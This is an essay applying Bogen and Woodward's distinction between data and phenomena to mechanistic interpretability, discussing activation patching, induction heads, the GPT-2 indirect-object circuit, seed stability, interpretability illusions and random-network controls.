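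Researchers must also choose what to replace an activation with. The invented run restores a clean value, but many experiments remove a component's contribution instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including setting the output to zero, to its average over other prompts, or to its value on an altered prompt. There is no reason to think that zero is a neutral value for the network. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, add that the direction of patching changes what the experiment tests. Putting a clean value into an altered run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting an altered value into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the component. If two heads can each carry the name, restoring either one may help a great deal, even though removing just one may do no harm.

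Most of Zhang and Nanda's results on names are averages over 500 sentences, so variation between sentences doesn't fully explain why the methods disagree. Patching more sentences in the same way will give a steadier average, but that average will still depend on the method.

Effects do vary between individual sentences, however. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for one input at a time. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. If the same were true of the head in the invented example, with a mean effect of 0.70, effects of 0.35 and 1.05 on other sentences would not be surprising. Wording can make an even larger difference. Wu and colleagues looked for the connections that matter most when the same model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. Their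 sentence templates fell into two groups, with hardly any overlap between the connections that mattered for each.

A single patching result is therefore a datum in much the same sense as a single thermometer reading, because both depend on the thing being studied and on many details of the experiment. The comparison is imperfect because readings of lead's melting point differ due to disturbances unrelated to lead, but a head may have different effects on two sentences because the network processes them differently. Méloux and colleagues therefore estimate the average effect over a population of prompt pairs. The researcher must decide which prompts belong to that population, while the melting point of lead doesn't depend on a similar decision.

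### An almost exact record

Interpretability researchers have much better access to their subject than most experimenters. Chris Olah points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that they can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons. The number stored in an activation record is also the one that the network used, so nothing in a network corresponds to the small gap between the lead and the temperature sensor.

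The exactness is limited because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the last 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences between runs of the same model to this dependence on the order of addition. Graphics processors (GPUs), which usually run language models, split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order can change with the number of other texts the chip is processing at the same time. A repeat run may give identical results in the same batch of texts and slightly different results in another.

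These differences can grow when a model writes a long answer, because one changed token alters everything that follows. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which models always chose the most probable next token. Across 12 hardware and batch settings, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems still varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) classified a model's behaviour in a series of episodes, then repeated the process in two numerical formats of lower precision. The classifications matched those from the more precise format in only 88.4% and 89.6% of episodes.

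A single patching run doesn't generate a long answer, so rounding should usually matter less. One common format, bfloat16, keeps eight binary digits, so logits between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of 0.0625. A step of that size in the patched score would change the effect in the invented example by about 0.01, which is small compared with the gap between 1.04 and 0.49 that Zhang and Nanda found when they changed how they altered the prompt. Researchers can reduce rounding differences with more precise formats, or remove them with software that fixes the order of addition.

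Even so, checking the record can raise familiar laboratory problems. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compares stored activations from three models under different batch sizes, precisions and GPUs. For two of the models, the highest-precision runs used a different GPU from the others. Those comparisons measure the combined effect of GPU and precision, so the study does not attribute the differences to precision alone.

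### Running both sides of a comparison

In most sciences, nobody can observe the same case both with and without a cause. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so medical researchers compare groups of patients and estimate the difference. The physicists at CERN could not repeat an event without the stray neutrons. A researcher who patches a network can run it twice with the same weights and tokens, changing only one activation. Méloux and colleagues note that the effect for one input and one alteration can then be calculated exactly. In the invented example, subtraction gives the change of 4.9, without any statistics.

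Measuring effects exactly takes a lot of computation. According to Méloux and colleagues, testing every connection takes two runs per connection per prompt. With 10,000 connections and 1,000 prompts, that makes 20 million runs. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which measures how steeply the output score changes as an activation begins to change, and multiplies this slope by the full difference between the clean and altered activations. It needs only a few passes through the network for each prompt, but it assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the approximate effects was often larger than their mean, whereas for the exact effects it was about half the mean. Many studies of circuits thus rely on estimates, which may be just as repeatable when they are inaccurate.

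### Deriving the data from the weights

Bogen and Woodward gave two reasons why theories do not systematically explain data. The causes of data are often too numerous and too hard for investigators to trace, and explaining the data would have little scientific point even if they could. The first reason does not apply to a neural network. Anyone with the weights of GPT-2 small, about 124 million numbers, can derive all the activations for a sentence and the result of any patch. For a 14-token sentence, this takes a few billion multiplications and additions, which a computer performs in a moment.

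Replaying the arithmetic is also a systematic explanation if it meets Bogen and Woodward's two requirements, detail and unification. It provides much more detail than their example from medicine, in which researchers trace the symptoms of Parkinson's disease to a shortage of dopamine in certain parts of the brain without equations linking the two. It arguably also unifies, since the same weights produce the activations for every possible text.

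But the replay uses 124 million weights rather than a few principles, and those weights describe only one trained model. Another model may complete the sentence in the same way with entirely different weights, and the replay would not show what the two have in common. Maxwell and Boltzmann could derive the gas laws without following each molecule, whereas replaying a network is more like following every molecule in one container. The replay also runs the object of study a second time, as a chemist might melt a second sample of lead, so it is not a theory of that object. On the most natural reading of Bogen and Woodward, then, the replay is a complete derivation but not a systematic explanation.

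Bogen and Woodward's claim that data are usually impossible to derive therefore has a large exception. Networks still give good support to their argument that judging whether data are reliable is largely separate from explaining them. The arithmetic explains a score from a run damaged by noise just as completely as a score from a run with a swapped name. Zhang and Nanda found signs of the damage by comparing what the name movers attended to in the two kinds of run. Deriving every number would not have shown them that they should make that comparison.

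### Models that predict data

Norelli and colleagues object more broadly to the separation of data from theory. They argue that machine learning researchers infer models directly from data and use them to predict data, without any phenomenon in between. Besides the network that predicts cancer from lung scans, they discuss a model that Nemlander and colleagues trained on patients' smoking histories and reported symptoms. It identified chest pain as an important sign of lung cancer, which more traditional models had given too little weight. They also discuss causal Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Xue and colleagues built such networks from tumour data and divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms. Norelli and colleagues regard models like these as low-level theories because they represent, generalise and explain.

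Norelli and colleagues' cases show that investigators can go from data to a useful model without first stating a phenomenon, but they are less convincing as examples of theories that predict data. The lung-scan network predicts whether a growth is malignant, not what the scan will show. Norelli and colleagues concede that its outputs are not data as such, and call them something like simulated data. They also admit that the network is a black box, which explains only in the minimal sense of indicating that features other than size must matter. The causal networks predict how outcomes are distributed among patients of a certain type, and a stable distribution of that kind looks more like a phenomenon than like one patient's record. The sentence that Norelli and colleagues quote against Bogen and Woodward says what theories "typically" cannot do, which is the sort of claim that Woodward withdrew.

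Interpretability, which they do not discuss, offers a stronger case than any of theirs. To test a proposed circuit, researchers commonly run the network on the clean prompt while holding every connection outside the circuit at its value from the altered prompt. They then compare the resulting score with the full model's score. This procedure gives a prediction for each individual sentence that researchers can check against an actual record.

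A closer parallel is an example from atmospheric science that Norelli and colleagues take from the philosopher Greg Lusk. Instruments record how the air absorbs light at different wavelengths, but different mixtures of gases can produce nearly the same record. Scientists therefore start from possible mixtures, use theory to calculate the record each would produce, and compare these with the actual record. Circuit researchers face a similar difficulty. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for the same copying task, and found that circuits from the same model could have different connections yet perform almost equally well. When several circuits predict the data equally well, a successful prediction does not show which connections the network relies on.

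## Features and circuits as phenomena

Researchers infer features and circuits from many activation records, much as the CERN team inferred neutral currents from photographs. No record contains a feature or a circuit itself. By Bogen and Woodward's criteria, a phenomenon should occur in varied settings, be detectable by more than one method, depend on a manageable number of causes, and be something a theory might explain. Two especially closely studied candidates are the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in a text, and the circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentence.

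### Induction heads

Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" later appears again. Two attention heads can together predict "Dursley" (treated here as one token). A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" contains the information that "Mrs" came before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses the current "Mrs" to find that position and raises the logit of the token there. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

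In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 language models. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where the model can't rely on familiar phrases. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and raise that token's logit.

Their larger question was whether these heads explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it using loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token:

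improvement = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Early in training, the improvement was below 0.15. It jumped to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. Since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, the models then typically gave the right token a probability one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The jump was about the same in models of very different sizes, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot contain the necessary pair of heads, never showed the jump. Olsson and colleagues also looked at all positions, to check that the jump was not an artefact of choosing tokens 50 and 500. Before the jump, predictions mostly stopped improving around token 50, and afterwards they kept improving beyond that point.

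The team also intervened on the models to test for causation. They changed the design of the models so that one layer could compare the current token with the token before each earlier position. One-layer models then made the jump too, and deeper models made it sooner. The team also removed attention heads from small trained models, in more than 50,000 tests. In small models with no feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They did not run removal tests on their largest models, and for some of those they had only about 15 snapshots from training. They also raised a rival explanation, that models may learn during this period to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible.

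Later studies support the existence of induction heads more clearly than their importance. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) again found a sudden fall in loss as the heads formed, this time in small models trained on a labelling task. Cutting off the trained model's first-layer heads from its output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the correct answers came from the second-layer induction heads. However, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. These heads and induction heads overlap little, although each group scores fairly high on the test for the other. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since a fall in loss over a long text is not the same as success at a task.

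The evidence that induction heads exist is strong by Bogen and Woodward's standards because it comes from the heads' behaviour on random tokens, the timing of their appearance in training, changes to the model's architecture, and removal of the heads. The same behaviour recurs, but not always through the same wiring. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where the earlier head copies the position of the previous "Mrs" and the later head attends to the token after it.

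### The indirect-object circuit

The Mary-and-John sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object, the person who receives something, in sentences generated from 15 templates. To do this, it is enough to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does roughly this.

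"Interpretability in the Wild" traces a circuit backwards from the model's output using path patching, which replaces only what one head passes along chosen routes to particular parts of the network. It first identifies the heads that directly affect the choice of name, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
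|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", locate the first |
| Previous-token heads | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that record to locate the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
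| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are disabled |

Besides the path patching evidence, Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what a name mover head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. They replaced these heads' output with the output the heads produce on sentences with different position information. The model's score fell at least 88% as much as when they interfered with the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% as large. The heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the position of the first "John". This is a new use for induction heads, which usually promote the token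 they find.

The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, an extra mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John.

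Whether the circuit has few causes depends on how one counts. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each matters only at particular positions, and these pairs of head and position are 1.1% of all such pairs. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward blocks running throughout. When they disabled every feed-forward block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit depends on much computation that the table omits.

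Disabling all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, unexpectedly took over. The circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's score, but it failed the hardest tests of completeness. Researchers are still amending it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which examines whether circuits can explain a model's errors as well as its successes, keeps the original heads and searches for others to add. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs, and by Franco and colleagues, who found that circuits for individual prompts fall into families.

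Independent rediscovery would strengthen the case, but it is becoming hard to arrange. AI agents can now search for circuits, and some can already describe this one from published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to the "canonical heads" in the published work. The answer credits that work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An agent that reports finding the circuit may therefore be repeating the published result.

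### Phenomenon or explanation?

Philosophers who study mechanisms would probably call the circuit a mechanism rather than a phenomenon. They usually define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces or maintains a phenomenon, and Williams and colleagues adopt this definition. The phenomenon that the circuit produces would be GPT-2's preference for "Mary".

Kästner and Crook think of interpretability in this way in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They recommend strategies from the life sciences, including decomposition (dividing a phenomenon into smaller functions), localisation (assigning each function to a part) and recomposition (rebuilding the system from the parts). Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Chris Olah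 and his colleagues generated images that strongly activated its neurons and traced the neurons' connections back to the input. To check whether the neurons recognised only a few curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that they responded whatever the colour or fill. Finally, the team set the weights of a similar network by hand, following their account of the circuit, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

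Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test. It shows that the proposed organisation can detect curves, but it is weaker evidence that no other organisation would do equally well, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found very different circuits with nearly the same performance. Whether or not the test was severe, the team was testing an explanation of curve detection, so the circuit seems to belong with theories rather than phenomena.

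Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who compare features to unseen particles, likewise treat the network's visible behaviour as the thing to be explained. But Bogen and Woodward do not equate phenomena with what people see. "GPT-2 small picks the indirect object" is itself inferred from many outputs and depends on how they are scored. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The figures probably differ because the model can rank "Mary" above "John" but some other word above both, as Wang and colleagues' average probability of 49% for the right name would suggest. The behaviour therefore counts as a phenomenon only because people can infer it reliably, and the same might be true of the circuit.

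The circuit is also hard to treat as an explanatory theory. It traces in detail how the output depends on certain heads, which is part of what Bogen and Woodward mean by systematic explanation. But it unifies very little, because the list of 26 heads covers only one task in one model, whereas the theory of Weinberg and Salam covers weak interactions everywhere.

Alternatively, the circuit is the phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward allow phenomena to be unobserved processes, which can help cause other things. The Weinberg–Salam theory explains neutral currents, for example, and these in turn help produce photographs. Researchers likewise want to explain facts about circuits, such as why induction heads form so suddenly and why GPT-2 has backup name movers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favors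 networks that still work when a part fails. The drawback is that every detail of a circuit diagram becomes part of the phenomenon, including connections that another search might have left out.

A more flexible answer is that whether a circuit counts as a phenomenon depends on the question. Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms are nested. A neuron's firing may be a simple step in one explanation, and may itself be explained in another by the channels in the cell's membrane. Similarly, the circuit explains why GPT-2 writes "Mary", and the training process might explain why GPT-2 has the circuit.

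This answer fits both literatures best, but it needs a restriction, because the term "phenomenon" would be empty if it covered every pattern someone asked about. Bogen and Woodward insist that phenomena belong to the world, so anyone who wants to know why a circuit formed needs good evidence first that it exists. Williams and colleagues are less demanding and would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches the network's "real" structure. A circuit that is merely a useful division would not be a phenomenon in Bogen and Woodward's sense.

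The claim that many models contain induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed, is about a phenomenon. It is separate from the claim that these heads produce most in-context learning, which is an explanation. The 2025 work on function-vector heads challenges that explanation but relies on the phenomenon, because it has to identify induction heads to compare them with function-vector heads.

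### How general must a phenomenon be?

Every pure sample of lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, but the indirect-object circuit belongs to one set of weights, so all copies of GPT-2 small count as one specimen. The circuit might still be a phenomenon, though a local one specific to GPT-2 small, because a single object can have stable features if they persist through changes in conditions. Bogen and Woodward's examples include one such feature, the rate at which the sun emits neutrinos.

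Researchers usually hope their findings will hold beyond the model they studied. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology and expect to find "phenomena that are likely to be found in broader circumstances". Their preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same series, gave mixed results. As in the smaller model, only a few heads directly affected the choice of name, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

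Researchers need to study other networks to find out whether a circuit recurs. Repeating the search on the same model measures how repeatable the search is, like taking repeated readings from one sample of lead. For example, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how two protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words, detect repeated segments. The researchers extracted a circuit from each model five times, each time with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a procedure). In one of the models, ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any of the five circuits appeared in at least four, but only 3,394 of 9,461 individual neurons did.

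### Training, size and random seeds

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 saved snapshots. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, close to the period Olsson and colleagues had reported. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

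Individual heads did not keep their jobs. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while the model went on doing the task. To see whether the procedure had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads:

share = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling all heads that could affect that step

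The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and did not change dramatically when heads changed roles. The procedure was also similar, though not identical, across model sizes. The 160-million-parameter model, for example, had no duplicate-token heads. GPT-2's negative name movers lowered the right name's score, but similar heads in Pythia helped by lowering the wrong name's score.

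The same sequence of steps recurred, rather than the same set of heads. The evidence is limited, however, because all Pythia models share a design and a training set, and the team used only 70 sentences for this task. The team also worked out the procedure from a fully trained model and then looked for it in earlier snapshots. This method can show that a familiar procedure persists, but it could miss an unfamiliar one running alongside it.

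Retraining a model from different random starting weights is the nearest equivalent to melting a second sample of lead. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this for 26 designs, training 50 copies of each smaller design and five of each 12-layer one. For every attention head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged the similarity scores. A score of 1 means that every copy contains a head with the same pattern.

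In one eight-layer design, the average similarity score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and stability fell as prompts grew longer. Bali and colleagues warn that circuits found in a single training run may be "stochastic artifacts", but the scores do not show this directly. An average of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of heads recur, and heads that attend to the same tokens may copy different information from them. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed it, but the team measured it on a different scale, so it is hard to judge how much more stable it was.

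Stability also depended on the training method. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks the weights during training, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable, and models trained with and without it predicted text about equally well. So "the same design and data" may not define a kind of network as precisely as "pure lead" defines a substance, and the claim that a circuit recurs may have to include the training method too.

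Features raise a further question, namely what it would mean for two networks to have the same one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares networks trained from different seeds, from a two-layer model up to the smallest Pythia. Their feature directions disagree when compared entry by entry, but they match after a rotation of the whole space of activations. A rotation R leaves the measured strength of every feature unchanged:

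(Rφ) · (Rh) = φ · h

If one network has a feature direction φ = (1, 0) and an activation h = (3, 4), the feature's strength is their dot product, 3. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn gives the direction (0, 1) and activation (−4, 3) of a second network, and the strength is still 3. Applying the first network's direction to the second network's activation would give −4, which is meaningless. On this account, a direction is specific to one network, but many networks can share the same pattern of relations between directions.

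That would make features more like phenomena, if the match is genuine. A rotation of lists with 768 entries has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 adjustable angles, so a good fit to a small sample would prove little. A rotation chosen on some activations must also align others. Even then, the shared pattern could be divided into features in more than one way, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features.

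Coarser patterns may recur more easily. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a model's attention heads respond to different kinds of tokens during training, and the maps for four models trained from different seeds had much the same overall shape. But a description can be so coarse that every network fits it, and the researchers note a tension between wanting the maps to agree and wanting them to reveal real differences between models.

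The evidence across model families is better for induction heads than for the indirect-object circuit. Induction heads occur in Anthropic's models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which differ in design and training data. The indirect-object procedure is well supported in GPT-2 small and Pythia, though some of the heads involved differ. Both mechanisms perform tasks that small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that models would differ more on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions.

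## Judging whether the data are reliable

The evidence for induction heads and the indirect-object circuit comes largely from interventions on networks, so its reliability depends on how reliable those interventions are. Interpretability researchers do versions of nearly all the checks that Bogen and Woodward list, including controlling for rival causes and testing equipment, and these checks have sometimes revealed problems.

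### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Activation patching usually replaces the whole output of a component. But researchers identify features with directions, so they often want to replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, h_A the stored activation and h_B the activation in the current run. The patched activation is then

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

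This sets the supposed feature to its stored strength and leaves every component perpendicular to v unchanged. If the output changes as expected, that suggests, but may not establish, that the network represents the feature along v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network to show how this conclusion can be wrong. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers from it, and outputs x again:

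(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first hidden number is disconnected, since nothing later depends on it. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the signal.

Suppose a researcher patches along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two numbers, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The formula adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the third number, which normally carries the input. The patch picked up the difference between the runs from the disconnected first number and changed the output through the dormant second number.

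This is confounding in Bogen and Woodward's sense, because something other than the phenomenon produces the same data, as stray neutrons did at CERN. Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real language model, using GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John sentences. The S-inhibition heads pass on whether the giver's name came first or second, and the name movers use this information. The team used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information. The method trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in the intended way.

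They searched in two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers: the residual stream, which must carry the signal, and a feed-forward block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They then tested the directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that they had not used in the search. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model would on average favour neither name.

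| What the team patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect vanished when the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole block even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream held up in both comparisons. The problem can easily arise in feed-forward blocks, since this one turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 hidden dimensions disconnected from the output. The team could still find a direction with a strong effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which contain nothing learned about names.

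In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, object to the word "illusion". They think such patches reveal facts about how a network spreads information over many numbers. They also doubt that there was much to explain, since patching along the direction in the feed-forward block made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A percentage reduction can look impressive when hardly anything has changed. For example, the model's preference halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though its behaviour stays the same.

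That warning is fair in general but does not fit this case well. GPT-2 small typically prefers the right name by 3.5 logits, or about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of this leaves about 1.9 logits, or between 6 and 7 to 1, a considerable change even though the model still prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same signal, and three components with this effect would be enough to reverse the answer.

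The two teams also disagree about an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL, each for a single pair of facts, for example to make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches worked, but again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reply that a direction trained and tested on one pair needs only to force one answer, so its success is not evidence of how the model recalls facts. They are right about the design, and a careful user of the method would train on many facts and test on others. But their criticism also supports the original warning, because it gives another reason why a successful patch may not show where a network stores information.

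### Networks with known answers

Researchers can test equipment by calibrating it, which means trying it on something whose properties are already known. Woodward describes how physicists at CERN restarted their search for the Z particle after a Christmas shutdown in 1983. They first checked that the apparatus still detected W particles, which they had discovered the year before, and that these had the expected mass. This gave them some confidence in the new data, although they had not examined every part of the machine for faults.

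Interpretability researchers can go further and build networks that contain the circuits they want to detect. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. InterpBench is a collection of networks made to contain known circuits. If a search method misses these circuits, there is little reason to trust it on other networks. If it finds them, that is weaker evidence in its favour, because ordinary training may produce backup heads and dormant routes that a built network lacks.

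Wu, Geiger and colleagues calibrated the test for illusions on the network with three hidden numbers, another case with a known answer. Both teams accept that h₃ carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu, Geiger and colleagues patched with this shorter vector from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test classified the correct direction as an illusion.

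However, the result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full change. Wu, Geiger and colleagues mention that the original code rescaled the vector, and they expect this to make the correct direction look even worse, but by this calculation it removes the problem.

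Rescaling does not fix the test, though. Without its disconnected part, the misleading direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) also points along (0, 2, 1), so after rescaling it passes too. Neither version of the test distinguishes the right direction from the wrong one in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the three hidden numbers would let the misleading direction take over the role of h₃. In GPT-2, the same kind of rotation would require mixing the activations of different components. Although their test did separate the feed-forward block from the residual stream, which Wang and colleagues' circuit gave them independent reasons to distinguish, it has not passed calibration on the one network where the right answer is known.

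### Dead fish and random weights

A blank control applies the whole procedure to a case where the phenomenon cannot be present. Chadwick's secret test of Pettersson's assistants was a blank control. Joseph Weber faced a similar test by accident. Woodward recounts that Weber reported signs of gravitational waves in another group's data that should have contained only noise because of a misunderstanding about synchronisation.

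*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the best-known blank control in brain research. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal was related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests it ran. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on volumes that respond to nothing will produce about 500 false alarms.

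A neural network with random weights can play the part of the salmon, since it has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this control to probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. The network was BERT, a language model from 2018, and the property was whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. The researchers trained a probe on each layer, using 1,000 sentences, then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They calculated

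p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If seven of the 100 copies had matched the trained network, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest possible p with 100 copies is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The probe did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained network. But its results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies in any layer, although the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable from those for the random copies.

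Correcting for the number of tests would not remove this problem, because the probes on random networks do predict the property. Random weights scramble the lists of numbers that represent words but don't necessarily erase the differences between them, so a probe that can still recognise "wonderful" will do fairly well on film reviews. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no grammatical information, since much of that information is already in the numbers that represent the individual tokens. The control therefore counts against the claim that a layer has learned to compute a property, but not against the claim that the property can be read from it.

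Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did this for the trained models, the same models before any training, and versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a further control, they ran the trained models on noise by giving every occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, so that no word had a stable representation.

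A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of candidate features, too many for people to read through. The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model write a description of what each feature responded to. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and had to judge, from the description, whether the marks were in the right places. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

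In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. A high score therefore does not show that a feature comes from training. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smaller models, which is consistent with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained one-layer networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because particular words and ideas are rare and a random network can preserve that sparsity.

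Bogen and Woodward point out that laboratories have often given the first sorting of bubble-chamber photographs to people with no training in physics. These workers did not need to understand the interactions they were looking for, but the physicists needed to know how often the workers made mistakes. The language model has a similar job in Heap and colleagues' experiment. The noise control provides some assurance of its reliability, since the model scored close to chance when the features followed no stable pattern that a description could capture.

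The results from random networks are harder to interpret than those from the dead salmon, because a random network does process text, if only by preserving patterns already in it, while a dead fish does not process photographs. Heap and colleagues allow that a sparse autoencoder may describe this simple processing correctly. The noise control is closer to a true blank than the random networks are.

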